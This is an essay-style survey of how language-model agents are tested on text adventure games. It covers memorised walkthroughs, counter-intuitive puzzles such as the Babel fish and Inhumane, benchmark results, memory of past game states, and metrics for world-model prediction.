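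A model cannot have read the solution to a newly written game. *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*, by the blogger derekjames, describes a very small game made for this reason. In one of its first puzzles, a crank in one room rotates a chamber in another, and the chamber's position determines which passages are open. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got through the rotating chamber. Since it had no walkthrough to recall, it must have worked out which way to turn the crank or found it by trial and error.

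But the harness also contributed to the result. It gave the agent a map to update, a list of hypotheses to revise, a diagram of causes and effects, and a step before each action to consider what it would learn. The result therefore reflects the model and harness together more than the model alone. A new game can also reuse old ideas. Rotating rooms appeared in earlier adventures, so a model may recognise the type of puzzle without having seen this one. That seems fair, since experienced human players do the same.

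Writing a good new game takes a lot of work, and a small game can't test whether an agent can keep track of its plans for 500 commands. Cui and colleagues propose having one model write the games, a person check them, and another model play them. This would reduce the work, but models may tend to write puzzles that other models can easily guess. Strong models succeed on TextWorld's generated games, which suggests that they can act sensibly without a remembered walkthrough, but the worlds in those games are very simple.

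A third option is to alter a known game. One way is to change the solution but keep the words. In the lighthouse game, an experimenter could move the key from the sill to a hook in the Boat Shed. An agent playing from memory would go north, type "take key" and get the reply "You can't see any such thing." Its next few commands would show whether it can drop the remembered plan and search. The other way is to keep the solution but change the words, so that the lighthouse becomes a windmill and the locker a chest. An agent that knows the original only by name would lose its advantage, while one that reasons about locks and keys should do about as well as before.

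TextWorld's recipe and theme settings make both changes easy. Changing Zork I would mean editing and recompiling the program, then checking that a player can still finish the game.

An agent may score lower on an altered game because the change made the game harder or because its memory of the original misled it. A human who knew the old solution might make the same mistakes. Experimenters could separate these explanations by giving both versions to people who have never played either. If those people do equally well on both, the difficulty hasn't changed, and the model's drop in score measures how much it relied on what it remembered.

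## Puzzles that fit or defy common sense

A language model has common-sense knowledge before it starts a text adventure, such as where people keep milk and what keys are for. This knowledge helps in any game whose puzzles work as a reader would expect, while a remembered walkthrough helps with only one game. In games whose puzzles defy common sense, the same knowledge can make the model play worse than it would without it.

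Suppose a player has to put an object in the right one of ten places, trying one at a time. A player with no idea where it belongs needs 5.5 tries on average. A player who tries the places in the order common sense suggests needs only one try if the first place is right, but all ten if the game's author chose the last.

### Four kinds of puzzle

| Kind of puzzle | Example | What the player's knowledge does |
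|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | To put a hot apple on a table, heat it in the microwave first. | Supplies the answer |
| Genre convention | In a maze of identical rooms, drop a different object in each to tell them apart. | Supplies the answer to anyone who knows the genre |
| Invented rule | A crank in one room turns another room some distance away. | Suggests what to test |
| Counter-intuitive solution | Score points by dying in traps. | Points the wrong way |

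The household chores in ALFWorld require everyday knowledge. *StateAct* (2024) lists six types of chore, including cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere. If the task is to put a cool tomato on a table, the player has to know that a fridge cools things.

Text adventures have conventions that apply almost nowhere else. Experienced players pick up every portable object, examine everything and never enter dark places without a lamp. Language models have probably learned these habits from game transcripts and reviews.

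Magic words, spells and strange machines follow rules that the author made up, so the player can't get the answer from outside knowledge and has to experiment. A counter-intuitive puzzle is even harder, because the player has a good reason not to try the solution.

Whether a puzzle fits common sense can depend on the player's experience. One game described below hides a key in a container outlined in glowing moss, which the player can see only after putting out the torch. A newcomer might try that out of curiosity, while a player who learned from Zork that darkness is deadly has a reason to avoid it.

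### Tidying a house with common sense

Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*, built TextWorld Commonsense, a tidying game, to test everyday knowledge in isolation. Jansen and Côté later rebuilt it for their faster simulator. In one easy game, the player finds a pair of dirty underpants in a laundry room and has to choose between a washing machine, a clothes drier, a shelf, a work table and a bench. The player has to notice that the underpants are dirty, because the drier would be a sensible place for clean, wet ones.

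The designers took their objects from websites that teach English vocabulary. Ten people then rated whether the game's answers made sense, and 669 of their 700 ratings were positive. The designers also collected 300 ratings of places that the game counts as wrong, and in 47 cases the rater thought the place was reasonable. There is therefore sometimes more than one sensible answer, and a sensible player will sometimes waste a few commands on one that the game rejects.

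The experiment compared agents that read only the game's text with agents that could also consult ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as the usual location of an apple. At each turn, the agents with ConceptNet looked up the links between the objects they had seen so far and used them to choose among the admissible commands. Each agent trained for 100 games and could issue up to 50 commands per game. The table gives average scores over ten runs, as a percentage of the maximum. The easy games have one object, the medium games two or three, and the hard games six or seven, sometimes spread over two rooms.

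| Agent | Easy, familiar objects | Medium, familiar | Hard, familiar | Easy, new objects | Medium, new | Hard, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 86 | 74 | 54 | 79 | 52 | 27 |
| With ConceptNet links | 89 | 78 | 51 | 83 | 56 | 28 |
| With links chosen by hand | 92 | 88 | 54 | 89 | 71 | 26 |
| With word vectors trained partly on ConceptNet | 96 | 85 | 57 | 81 | 80 | 29 |

Automatic lookup helped very little. Scores rose by three or four points on easy and medium games, which is less than the typical variation between runs, and fell on hard games with familiar objects. Links chosen by hand raised scores on medium games by 14 points with familiar objects and 19 with new ones. The agents could therefore use relevant facts but had trouble finding them. ConceptNet directly links only 12.2% of the game's object-place pairs. To get from a cap to a hat rack, for example, the agent has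 to go through "head" and "hat".

The retrieval also brought in many useless facts. Murugesan and colleagues got better results when they kept only the links between objects and containers than when they kept every link. *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (2020) had already reported that too much knowledge could overwhelm an agent.

Extra facts made no clear difference on hard games, where every agent nearly always used up its 50 commands. An agent that knows where a cap belongs still has to find the cap, remember the hat rack and carry the cap there. Sixteen people who played the same games needed close to the minimum number of commands at every difficulty level. Even on the easy games, which take two commands, the agent with ConceptNet used about 14.

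These agents had to learn to read and to play at the same time. Today's general models start with far more knowledge of where things belong, and the best ones complete every ALFWorld chore in *TALES*, so the remaining difficulty is applying that knowledge to the right problem.

Cui and colleagues describe a ScienceWorld task in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing without extended thinking, had to find some lead and freeze it. The model searched the kitchen and opened the freezer, a very unlikely place to find lead. The word "freeze" may have suggested the freezer as a tool, but the household knowledge that freezers freeze things doesn't help with lead, which is solid below about 327°C. The kitchen thermometer in the game read 10 degrees.

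### Puzzles that mislead on purpose

The Babel fish puzzle in Infocom's The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy is perhaps the best-known example of an absurd solution. The player is in the hold of an alien spaceship and needs a Babel fish, a small creature that translates any language when placed in the ear. A machine dispenses one at the press of a button. The solution builds up through a series of failures:

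1. The player presses the button. The fish shoots across the room and through a hole under a hook.
2. The player hangs a dressing gown on the hook. The fish hits the gown, slides to the floor and disappears down a drain.
3. The player covers the drain with a towel. The fish lands on it, but a cleaning robot rushes out, grabs the fish and leaves through a small panel in the wall.
4. The player puts a satchel in front of the panel. The robot crashes into it and the fish flies into the air, where a second cleaning robot catches it.
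5. The player puts a pile of junk mail on the satchel. The mail flies up with the fish, the second robot busies itself collecting the paper, and the fish lands in the player's ear.

The puzzle is fairer than it looks, although nobody could plan the whole solution from the start. Each attempt reveals one new obstacle, and each remedy is an ordinary use of an ordinary object, so an agent that reads the replies closely can solve it one step at a time. The junk mail is the cruel part because it lies outside the player's house at the start of the game, and the house and the rest of the Earth are gone by the time the player needs it. A player who left it behind is in a dead state. Players who follow the convention of picking up everything avoid this, but someone using everyday judgement would leave the junk mail where it is.

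The Loud Room puzzle in Zork I depends on wordplay. The room is so noisy that it echoes the player's commands back, and the player can't pick up the platinum bar lying there. Typing "echo" changes the acoustics, after which the player can take the bar. Saying "echo" would do nothing to a real room, so the player has to find the clue in how the game prints its replies.

Inhumane goes further by reversing the goal. Andrew Plotkin wrote it as a parody of Infocom's Infidel, in which an explorer robs a pyramid full of traps. In Inhumane, the player scores by dying in the traps, so a competent adventurer who avoids them all makes no progress.

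The newest models do badly at Inhumane. In the 500-command runs that Cui and colleagues published, GPT-6 Astra averaged 20.0% of the points and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 22.2%. The walkthrough earns 77.8% of the points in its first 100 commands and all of them within 200. Inhumane is one of 26 games in Cui and colleagues' Jericho set whose walkthroughs collect every point within 200 commands. GPT-6 Astra's next-lowest score among those games was 64.4%, on Adventureland. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly worse on one other short game, Hunter, in Darkness (20.0%).

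The game's length can't explain this gap, and the models had plenty of commands left to experiment with. The walkthrough's scores are all multiples of one-ninth of the total, and Claude Opus 5.5's average is exactly two-ninths. That would fit a run where the player collects a couple of rewards and never works out where the rest come from. An agent that noticed its score rising after a death could have drawn the right conclusion, but dying on purpose seems to conflict with the instruction to finish with the highest score.

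The scores don't prove that a reluctance to die held the models back, since the cause could also be a single hard obstacle or a lack of written solutions to remember. On Infidel, the more famous game with the conventional goal, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.8% but Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 6.0%. The next step would be to read what the agents wrote before and after each death.

### Two cases of discovery

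GPT-6 Astra did better with the cockerel in Break-In, the little-known game from the previous section, where it got into the coop by wearing a red hat that resembled the bird's comb. Few people would expect to fool a bird with a hat, but the solution rests on an everyday fact about cockerels, which the model had to apply to an object made for another purpose. Cui and colleagues treat this as the kind of abstraction they wanted Jericho to measure, which recalling a walkthrough can't demonstrate. The case shows that a current model can use common sense to reach an unusual idea, but not that it can give up common sense when a game contradicts it, as Inhumane requires.

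The game with the crank and the rotating room, also from the previous section, tests an invented rule. It has ten rooms, and its first big puzzle involves a central room with only two openings. The player finds a handle in one room, fits it into a crank in another and turns it, which rotates the central room two rooms away. A diagram beside the crank shows which sides of the central room are now open.

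Derek James's *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (June 2026) described how agents using models up to Claude Opus 4.8 failed at this puzzle. Some tried to solve the diagram itself. Others thought the crank opened and closed exits in the crank room. Agents that connected the crank with the central room usually got the direction wrong. When the diagram showed south as open, they looked for a new door on the south side of the room they were in. They should have gone to the room south of the central one, whose north door now led into the central room.

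All three mistakes come from the reasonable expectation that turning a crank will affect something nearby, since most switches and handles do, and a player can usually see the result at once. Here the agent had to turn the crank, walk away, notice a change and connect it with the crank it had turned several commands earlier. The elaborate harness described in the previous section didn't prevent these mistakes, and James found that prompting the model to consider the world from an outside observer's point of view didn't help much either. Agents sometimes got through the rotating room by luck, so the earlier report of Claude Sonnet 4.6 passing it is weak evidence that the model understood it.

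Later that summer, an agent using Claude Opus 5 completed the game in 76 commands; the minimum is 48. It first guessed that the crank rotated the entrance hall, went to look and found nothing had changed. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock elsewhere, so it turned the crank again and went to check. The lock hadn't changed, but on the way back through the entrance hall the agent found the north passage open. It dropped that guess and correctly recorded that the crank turned the central room.

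Both guesses were wrong, but the agent stated each one clearly enough for a single trip to disprove it, and the trip happened to reveal the real effect. The agent went through a similar process with a magnifying glass, which the player has to use with the lantern to focus light on a panel. It formed three wrong hypotheses, wasted seven commands and nearly left the lantern behind.

This was one successful run, and the harness had changed the night before, so the success can't be credited to Claude Opus 5 alone. The harness was also developed over four months on this one game, and might help less in other games. Still, Claude Fable 5 had solved the rotating room in two of three earlier trials without finishing the game, which suggests that the newer models were part of the reason for the success. Models from only a few months before had failed with much of the same help.

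### Games with altered rules

These cases don't show how much worse an agent performs when a puzzle contradicts common sense. Experimenters can measure this by changing a game's rules and comparing the results.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, altered ALFWorld by moving objects, changing what an action requires and adding distracting objects. They compared two ways of training small open models. One agent practised only household chores. The other also had sessions with no chore, in which it was rewarded for how many of the world's places, objects and rules it discovered.

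With Qwen2.5-7B as the model, the two agents differed little on the ordinary game. The first completed 94.4% of chores and the second 96.9%, or 98.5% when it could look around before learning its task. On the altered versions, the first agent's success rate dropped substantially. The second agent, when it could look around first, had both the highest score and the smallest drop. Ye and colleagues call the fault "premature exploitation", which means acting on prior knowledge before learning enough about the place. Much of that prior knowledge came from training on the ordinary ALFWorld, so the experiment is better evidence about habits learned in one game than about common sense in general.

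*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 new text games with hidden rules, some deliberately counter-intuitive. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't. The player chooses from a list of valid actions every turn, so it doesn't have to guess which commands the parser accepts. It plays the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each. Ten games are identical on every attempt, while the other ten change their characters, menus or layout but keep the same underlying rule. In *Poisoner*, for example, the menu changes between attempts, and the player has to infer a king's tastes from which dishes he accepts.

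The table gives some of the results as percentages of a reference score for each game. The hardest games count three times as much as the others. The best score is the highest of a player's attempts, and the gain is the difference in score between the early and late attempts. OpenCode and Claude Code are harnesses originally made for programming.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
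| Best person at each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Average of all the people | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people still beat every agent. That comparison favours the people, because it uses the best score among 21 to 30 students at each game but averages each agent's score over three trials. The average student scored far below the leading agents. The students couldn't use programs or AI tools, which mattered in at least one game, where agents wrote code to work out the hidden rules. Strong models can evidently learn unfamiliar rules from feedback, and do it better than a typical student under these conditions.

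Agents can still learn false rules from a single failure. In *GemForge*, players combine ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems. After one failed combination, Claude Opus 5 wrote down "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete and settled on a plan worth 426 of a possible 791 points. In another run, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between attempts responded to one failure, combining jade with opal, by banning whole categories of combination the agent had never tried. The scores in that run were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. These rules didn't come from everyday knowledge about gems, but they blocked learning just as a mistaken expectation would.

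*Poisoner* shows how weak and strong models differ in their use of feedback. In one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three attempts, although the king had rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the dishes he had accepted and concluded that sourness didn't matter. After another accepted dish ruled out temperature, the model moved on to saltiness. Testing one property at a time works whether or not the king's tastes make sense.

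Some models lose part of what they have learned when the surroundings change. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when it played the same version of a game ten times, but by 2.2 when the version changed. Claude Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.1 to 3.5 points per attempt. In *SynergyCorp*, where the player has to please a series of bosses, Claude Opus 5 learned to use objects on the desk to predict what a boss wanted, and it applied this to new bosses. Claude Sonnet 5 started testing again with each new boss.

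*Learn2Play Bench* has no matching set of games with ordinary rules, so it can't show how many points agents lose because of counter-intuitive rules. *SciGame* (2026) makes that comparison, although its games are about scientific discovery and are not text adventures. Models infer a law from observations, and the law is either real or an altered, counterfactual version. With four observations, nine models recovered real laws from the history of science in 58.6% of attempts on average. For the altered versions of those laws, every model's success rate was zero.

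*SciGame* interprets this as strong evidence that familiar knowledge gets in the way, but another possible reason is that four observations are too few to work out an unfamiliar law. A model that recognises a law needs observations only to confirm it and fill in the numbers, while an unfamiliar law has to come from the data alone. A player with no expectations might fail too. On a second set of altered laws, an adaptive version of the task that did not fix the observations in advance raised GPT-6 Astra's success from 9.7% to 16.7% but lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's from 8.3% to 1.4%, so more freedom to investigate doesn't reliably help.

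### When prior knowledge helps and when it blocks learning

Prior knowledge helps most when a game has many possible actions and ordinary rules. Without it, an agent tidying a house would have to try every object in every place. It also helps in strange games, because most of any game is ordinary. A player solving the Babel fish puzzle has to know that a towel can cover a drain, and GPT-6 Astra had to know what a cockerel looks like.

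Common sense does harm when the agent treats a guess as settled. Whether the agent recovers depends partly on the game's feedback. The Babel fish machine shows the player exactly what went wrong. Turning the crank only updates the diagram beside it, which agents often misread, and the player has to walk elsewhere to see the effect. Recovery also depends on how easily the agent can try again. In *Learn2Play Bench*, an agent can test a silly idea and start over, but a player with one match or one pile of junk mail may not get a second chance. Acting on common sense first is reasonable in such a game if the agent watches for signs that the world works differently.

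The tone of the writing can be one of those signs. A comedy about an alien spaceship invites sillier experiments than a realistic story about an office worker. Human players adjust without much thought, and a model trained on many comic novels should be able to as well, but none of the experiments above tests this.

A cleaner experiment would use three versions of the same game. One would have ordinary rules, another would reverse them, and a third would replace the names with meaningless ones, as in TextWorld's basic theme, where a grape becomes "adj9 snack3". The third version would show how fast an agent learns with no expectations. If the agent needed more attempts on the reversed game than on the one with meaningless names, the difference would measure the harm done by common sense. The studies by Ye and colleagues and *SciGame* compare ordinary rules with altered ones but have no version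 with meaningless names, so they can't separate the harm of a wrong expectation from the loss of a helpful one.

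## Keeping track of the game world and predicting it

To play a text adventure, an agent has to know the current state of the game and predict what its next command would change. In the lighthouse game, it has to know that it is in the Boat Shed with a single match, and predict that a match struck there will burn out before it can light the lamp. An agent can have one of these abilities without the other. It may understand how matches work but forget that it has already struck its only one, or it may list its possessions correctly but not consider what striking the match would do.

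A world model is an agent's representation of the game's current state and the effect of each action. Researchers test the two parts differently. Most of the evidence for the current state is in the transcript of the run, but a command's result appears there only after the agent types the command.

### Mistakes about what is where

Cui and colleagues call the first ability Situated Awareness and use a program to find failures of it. After a run ends, the program enters the agent's commands into the game again, one at a time. At each turn it reads the game's internal record of where the agent is, what it is carrying, where each object is and which rooms the agent has visited. It then checks the object named in the command against that record and sorts the mistakes into three groups:

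| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The object exists nowhere in the game, and no reply has mentioned it. | "open toolbox" in the lighthouse game, which has no toolbox |
| Stale reference | An earlier reply mentioned the object, but it no longer exists. | "eat potato" after the player has turned the potato into a meal |
| Scope violation | The object is in a room that the agent has visited and left, and the agent isn't carrying it. | "take red wire" in the kitchen, when the wire is in the workshop |

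The first two examples are invented, but the red wire example comes from a ScienceWorld run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent had been in the workshop, where the wire lay on a table. It walked through the hallway to the kitchen, heated some lead with a lighter and then typed "take red wire". Its prompt still contained the description of the workshop, written in the present tense like the description of the kitchen.

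The definitions miss some mistakes. Suppose an agent that remembers a walkthrough types "take key" in the Boat Shed when the key is in the Lamp Room. The key exists, but the agent hasn't visited the Lamp Room and no reply has mentioned the key, so the command fits none of the three definitions. The program may therefore undercount the errors of models that play from memory.

The definitions also don't cover mistaken beliefs about the map. In another ScienceWorld run, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from the hallway to the workshop, picked up a metal pot and typed "go kitchen", although the workshop's only door led back to the hallway. Cui and colleagues found this mistake by reading the transcript.

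Such errors were labelled by hand in 28 runs, in which four configurations of Claude each played seven games. With or without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried about once per game to use something the game had not mentioned. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 2.9 times per game. Navigation errors averaged between 0.9 and 1.3 per game for the Sonnet models and 3.9 for Haiku. All four configurations more often made errors by ignoring feedback, for example by repeating a command that had just failed.

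Agents may also recover more easily from losing track of objects than from repeating failures. Cui and colleagues compared seven models' error rates on the easier frameworks with how much each model gained from 200 extra commands in Jericho. The rank correlation was −0.39 for Situated Awareness errors and −0.82 for repeated failures. With only seven models, a correlation of −0.39 is too weak to establish a relationship.

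### Misremembering a long run

A wrong belief does more harm when the agent acts on it for several turns. *TextQuests* reports that models playing Zork I recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. An agent with that belief walks to the wrong room before it can discover the mistake, and may then conclude that the matchbook is gone.

Models show a similar weakness with routes on the cliff in Wishbringer. To get back down, an agent only has to reverse the order of the commands it used to climb and swap each direction for its opposite. In an invented example, an agent that went up by typing "up", "northeast", "up" could get down by typing "down", "southwest", "down". Most of the models tested in 2025 struggled to do this, even though the whole route was in their prompts.

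Reversing a route works only where the passages run both ways. In the Zork I maze, some don't, and an agent also has to tell similar rooms apart, so it needs a map built from the connections it has seen. Phan and colleagues found that all the leading models of the time struggled there.

### Testing an agent's memory of its own run

Reading transcripts reveals striking errors but doesn't show how common they are. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured recall by questioning agents about games they had just played. Each agent played 15 Jericho games for up to 200 commands. A program then turned each run into about 80 questions, such as how many times the agent had entered the kitchen in the first 50 steps, and computed the answers from the game's log.

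Eleven people took the same test. They played, answered from memory, and then answered again with the transcript and a limit of 60 seconds per question. GPT-5.1 had the transcript in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Type of question | GPT-5.1 | People with the transcript | People from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 76.7 | 80.6 | 14.1 |
| Several linked facts | 35.7 | 59.4 | 9.8 |
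| Patterns across the run | 30.7 | 53.9 | 19.9 |
| Places and directions | 34.5 | 54.9 | 16.5 |
| Order of events | 54.1 | 76.0 | 49.1 |
| Causes and reasons | 57.6 | 47.4 | 24.2 |
| Things that didn't happen | 46.9 | 74.3 | 41.8 |
| All questions | 49.7 | 65.6 | 23.2 |

GPT-5.1 could usually find a single fact in its transcript, but it did much worse when it had to combine facts from different turns, as building a map or an inventory requires. It also scored low on things that didn't happen, and an agent that accepts a false suggestion about its past may act on it.

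The questions are hard even for people who can look up the answers. Allowing three minutes per question raised their score only to 71.6%. People recalled very little unaided, but players routinely finish adventures without knowing details such as how often they entered the kitchen, so a low score on this test doesn't rule out competent play. The failures on two kinds of question are more telling. No system could count objects across the whole world or find a route around obstacles, and both tasks depend on combining observations from different times.

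### Storing the world as a graph

Instead of rereading a long transcript, an agent can keep a separate record of the present state. One common form is a knowledge graph, a set of short statements that each link two things. The agent, or the program around it, updates the graph after every reply. In the lighthouse game, the first few updates would look like this:

| After | Statements removed | Statements added |
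|---|---|---|
| Opening text | | player – in – Boat Shed; locker – in – Boat Shed; Boat Shed – north – unknown |
| open locker | | locker – is – locked |
| north | player – in – Boat Shed; Boat Shed – north – unknown | player – in – Lamp Room; Boat Shed – north – Lamp Room; Lamp Room – south – Boat Shed; lamp – is – unlit; key – on – sill |
| take key | key – on – sill | player – has – key |

When the agent returns to the Boat Shed, the room's description is unchanged, but the graph shows that the locker is locked and the player has a key, which suggests trying the key on the locker. A simple search of the graph also finds the shortest known route between two rooms.

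Before language models could write their own commands, a knowledge graph also helped agents narrow the choice of commands. Zork I's 697-word vocabulary gives 485,809 ways to fill a command template with two blanks. If the agent uses only objects in its graph, and the graph holds ten, there are 100 ways. *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) took this approach. Cui and colleagues note that many reinforcement-learning agents of that period used a knowledge graph to represent the state or to guide the agent. *AriGraph* (2025) gave a language-model agent a knowledge graph that also serves as its world model.

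A graph is accurate only if the program updates it correctly. If the program misses a sentence saying that a match has burned out, the graph will still list a usable match. A graph of the current state also doesn't keep earlier observations, so an agent that records a locker but not the colour of its lock can't look up the colour later unless it kept the transcript.

*EMemBench* gives some evidence of what structured memory adds. One system it tests, *A-MEM*, stores linked notes in a growing network that the agent searches for answers. With *A-MEM*, Qwen3-32B answered 51.9% of questions correctly, up from 44.9% with the transcript alone, and Qwen2.5-32B rose from 40.8% to 51.4%. GPT-5.1 barely changed overall, from 49.7% to 49.9%. Its score rose from 34.5% to 46.0% on questions about places and directions but fell from 76.7% to 51.4% on questions about single facts. A search can miss a fact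 that a strong model would have found by reading the whole transcript.

*Mem0*, a system that extracts and stores only what seems important, helped more with rejecting false suggestions than with recalling facts. GPT-5.1 with *Mem0* scored 92.1% on questions about things that didn't happen but 43.4% on questions about single facts. Its memory probably held so little that it often found nothing, which is the right result when the event in question never happened.

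The strongest results on Jericho so far came from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which played 500-command games with the full history in the prompt and no separate memory such as a graph. Graphs may still help weaker models, or help in games too long to fit in a prompt, but *EMemBench* measured answers to questions rather than game scores.

### Predicting the game's next reply

The second ability is to predict what a command would do before issuing it. A text world model takes a state and a command and returns text describing the result. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model can write the prediction itself or write a program that simulates the world. A prediction may give the whole new state or only what has changed. For "take key", the change is that the key moves from the sill to the player.

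An agent with a good text world model could test commands in simulation before issuing them. In the Boat Shed, for example, it could simulate "strike match", predict that this would waste the match, and choose something else. This matters most in games with dead states, where issuing the wrong command may end the run.

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Ruoyao Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could predict one step ahead in a game. According to *Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), that test gave the model the complete true state. Unlike a player, the model therefore didn't have to infer anything hidden, so the test measured prediction separately from tracking.

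One-step prediction is now nearly perfect in simple environments. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites an experiment in which models trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs predicted about 99% of single steps correctly in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. TextWorld has been harder to predict. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained in the same way, and that model reproduced the game's next reply exactly in 64.7% of cases.

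### When the missing sentence is the one that matters

Exact match is a strict test because it counts a harmless change of wording as a failure. Similarity measures are more lenient, but they can give a wrong prediction a high score.

Suppose an agent in the Boat Shed uses a world model to predict what it would find to the north. The game's true reply is "A great lamp stands here, unlit. There is a brass key on the sill. The shed lies south." One prediction leaves out the sentence about the key, and another contains only that sentence. The table compares their word overlap with the true reply and how likely an agent would be to type "take key" after reading each text. The likelihoods are invented.

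| Text | Word overlap (F1) | Chance of "take key" | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reply | 1.00 | 80% | 1.00 |
| Without the key | 0.71 | 5% | 0.06 |
| Only the key | 0.62 | 75% | 0.94 |

F1 combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of true words that the prediction includes. The prediction without the key has a higher F1, but a planner that relied on it would have little reason to go north.

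The last column uses the measure that Huang and colleagues propose, in which a separate language model reads both texts and estimates how likely the next command is after each:

score = exp(−|log P(command, given the prediction) − log P(command, given the true reply)|)

For a single-token command, the score is the smaller probability divided by the larger, so the prediction without the key scores 0.05 / 0.80 ≈ 0.06. For longer commands, the score uses the average log-probability over the tokens. The score also falls when a prediction makes the command too likely, since a simulated game that is too easy would also mislead a planner.

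Huang and colleagues checked several measures by removing either irrelevant content or the object that the next action needed from true descriptions. A good measure should penalise removing the needed object more. Word overlap instead gave descriptions without that object the higher score, 0.96 against 0.80, and so did a GPT-4o judge, 0.82 against 0.47. The behaviour score gave them the lower score, 0.10 against 0.76.

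Further training then used the behaviour score as its reward. In TextWorld, exact matches rose from 64.7% to 73.1% for one model and from 69.5% to 72.7% for another, although the training didn't target exact wording.

In a more demanding test, an agent plays a task entirely inside the world model, and the researchers then enter the same commands in the real environment. Among the tasks the agent can solve in the real environment, they measure the share that also succeed this way. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the new training raised that share from 34.5% to 48.3% with Qwen3-8B as the agent, from 76.0% to 84.0% with GPT-4o, and only from 73.0% to 74.0% with GPT-5. Gains were less consistent in other settings, especially where the original model was already close to the maximum.

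### How errors add up

A plan of several commands needs several predictions, each built on the one before. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that n steps in a row are all right is pⁿ. The first row of this table uses the best exact-match rate from TextWorld, and the last uses the rate reported for the simplest environments:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 300 steps |
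|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 21% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 5% |

Zork I takes at least 300 commands to complete, so a simulator that is 99% accurate on each command would get through the whole game without an error only about one time in twenty.

The calculation is rough. It is too pessimistic in that many errors don't affect the plan, but too optimistic in that one error tends to cause others. For example, if the simulator loses track of the key, it will also wrongly predict that "take key" fails and that the locker stays shut.

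Whether errors build up also depends on whether old ones disappear. Suppose that each step adds ε wrong facts on average, and that a fraction L of the existing wrong facts survives to the next step. The number of wrong facts, e, then follows

e(next) = L × e + ε.

If a simulator adds an average of ε = 0.1 wrong facts per step and a fraction L = 0.5 of existing wrong facts remains after each step, the number of wrong facts levels off at ε / (1 − L) = 0.2. With L = 1, mistakes never go away, and 50 steps produce five wrong facts. Gao and colleagues make a more general argument and conclude that errors stay bounded only if L is below 1. Whether L is below 1 depends on what the model has learned. In a text adventure, a simulator that wrongly treats a door as open is right again once the simulated player closes it, but an error about a burnt match can last for the rest of the game.

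Real feedback interrupts this process. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, measured its effect in six simulated worlds where events continue without the player. Models had to name each part of the state that would change and give its new value, and a program compared their answers with the true simulation. This table shows average F1 scores near the start and end of the simulated period:

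| Information given to the model | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Full rules, no feedback | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Brief descriptions, no feedback | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Brief descriptions, true changes reported after each action | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The scores of models that learned the true changes as they went stayed nearly steady, even without the full rules. The comparison is imperfect because the models with feedback also controlled a character. When asked to forecast 48 time units ahead in one go, models averaged about 0.15, and none scored above 0.23.

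Without the full rules, models were better at predicting which rules would take effect (0.28 to 0.50) than at predicting the resulting values (0.03 to 0.15). In the lighthouse game, that would be like knowing that the locker will open but not what is inside. The eight models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash but none from Anthropic or the GPT-6 series, so the strongest current models may do better.

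Chen and colleagues also had the models run a world instead of playing in it. The models read a story in instalments and had to update the world's records to match, including steps that the story left out. For example, if a guard opens a gate with a card that a courier was carrying, the courier must have handed it over first. The best model, Qwen 3.8 Max, made 81% of the required changes but got only 74% of the checked relations right, such as which event had to cause or precede another. The models did worst on causal relations, where their average score fell from 0.68 when the world came with its objects and rules to 0.36 when they had to create those themselves. A model can therefore reach the right final state through an impossible sequence of events, which checking only that state wouldn't reveal.

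The imagined transcripts in *TALES* are an extreme case of prediction without feedback, because the models invented the game's replies and none were confirmed in the real game. A planner has to keep simulated events separate from its record of what has happened.

### Good predictions from poor notes

One might expect that a model which predicts the game's replies well must have a good picture of the game's state. Gao and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. They compare three designs:

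- **History only:** the model reads the whole transcript and predicts the next reply.
- **Notes and history:** the model first writes notes on the present state, then predicts from the notes and the transcript together.
- **Notes only:** the model writes notes, then has to predict from them without the transcript.

In the second design, a model could write the same useless note every turn and still predict perfectly by reading the transcript, so its predictions can't be used to judge its notes. In the third design, situations that call for different predictions need different notes. For example, if the agent's notes for the Boat Shed were the same with and without the key, it couldn't correctly predict the result of "unlock locker with key" in both cases.

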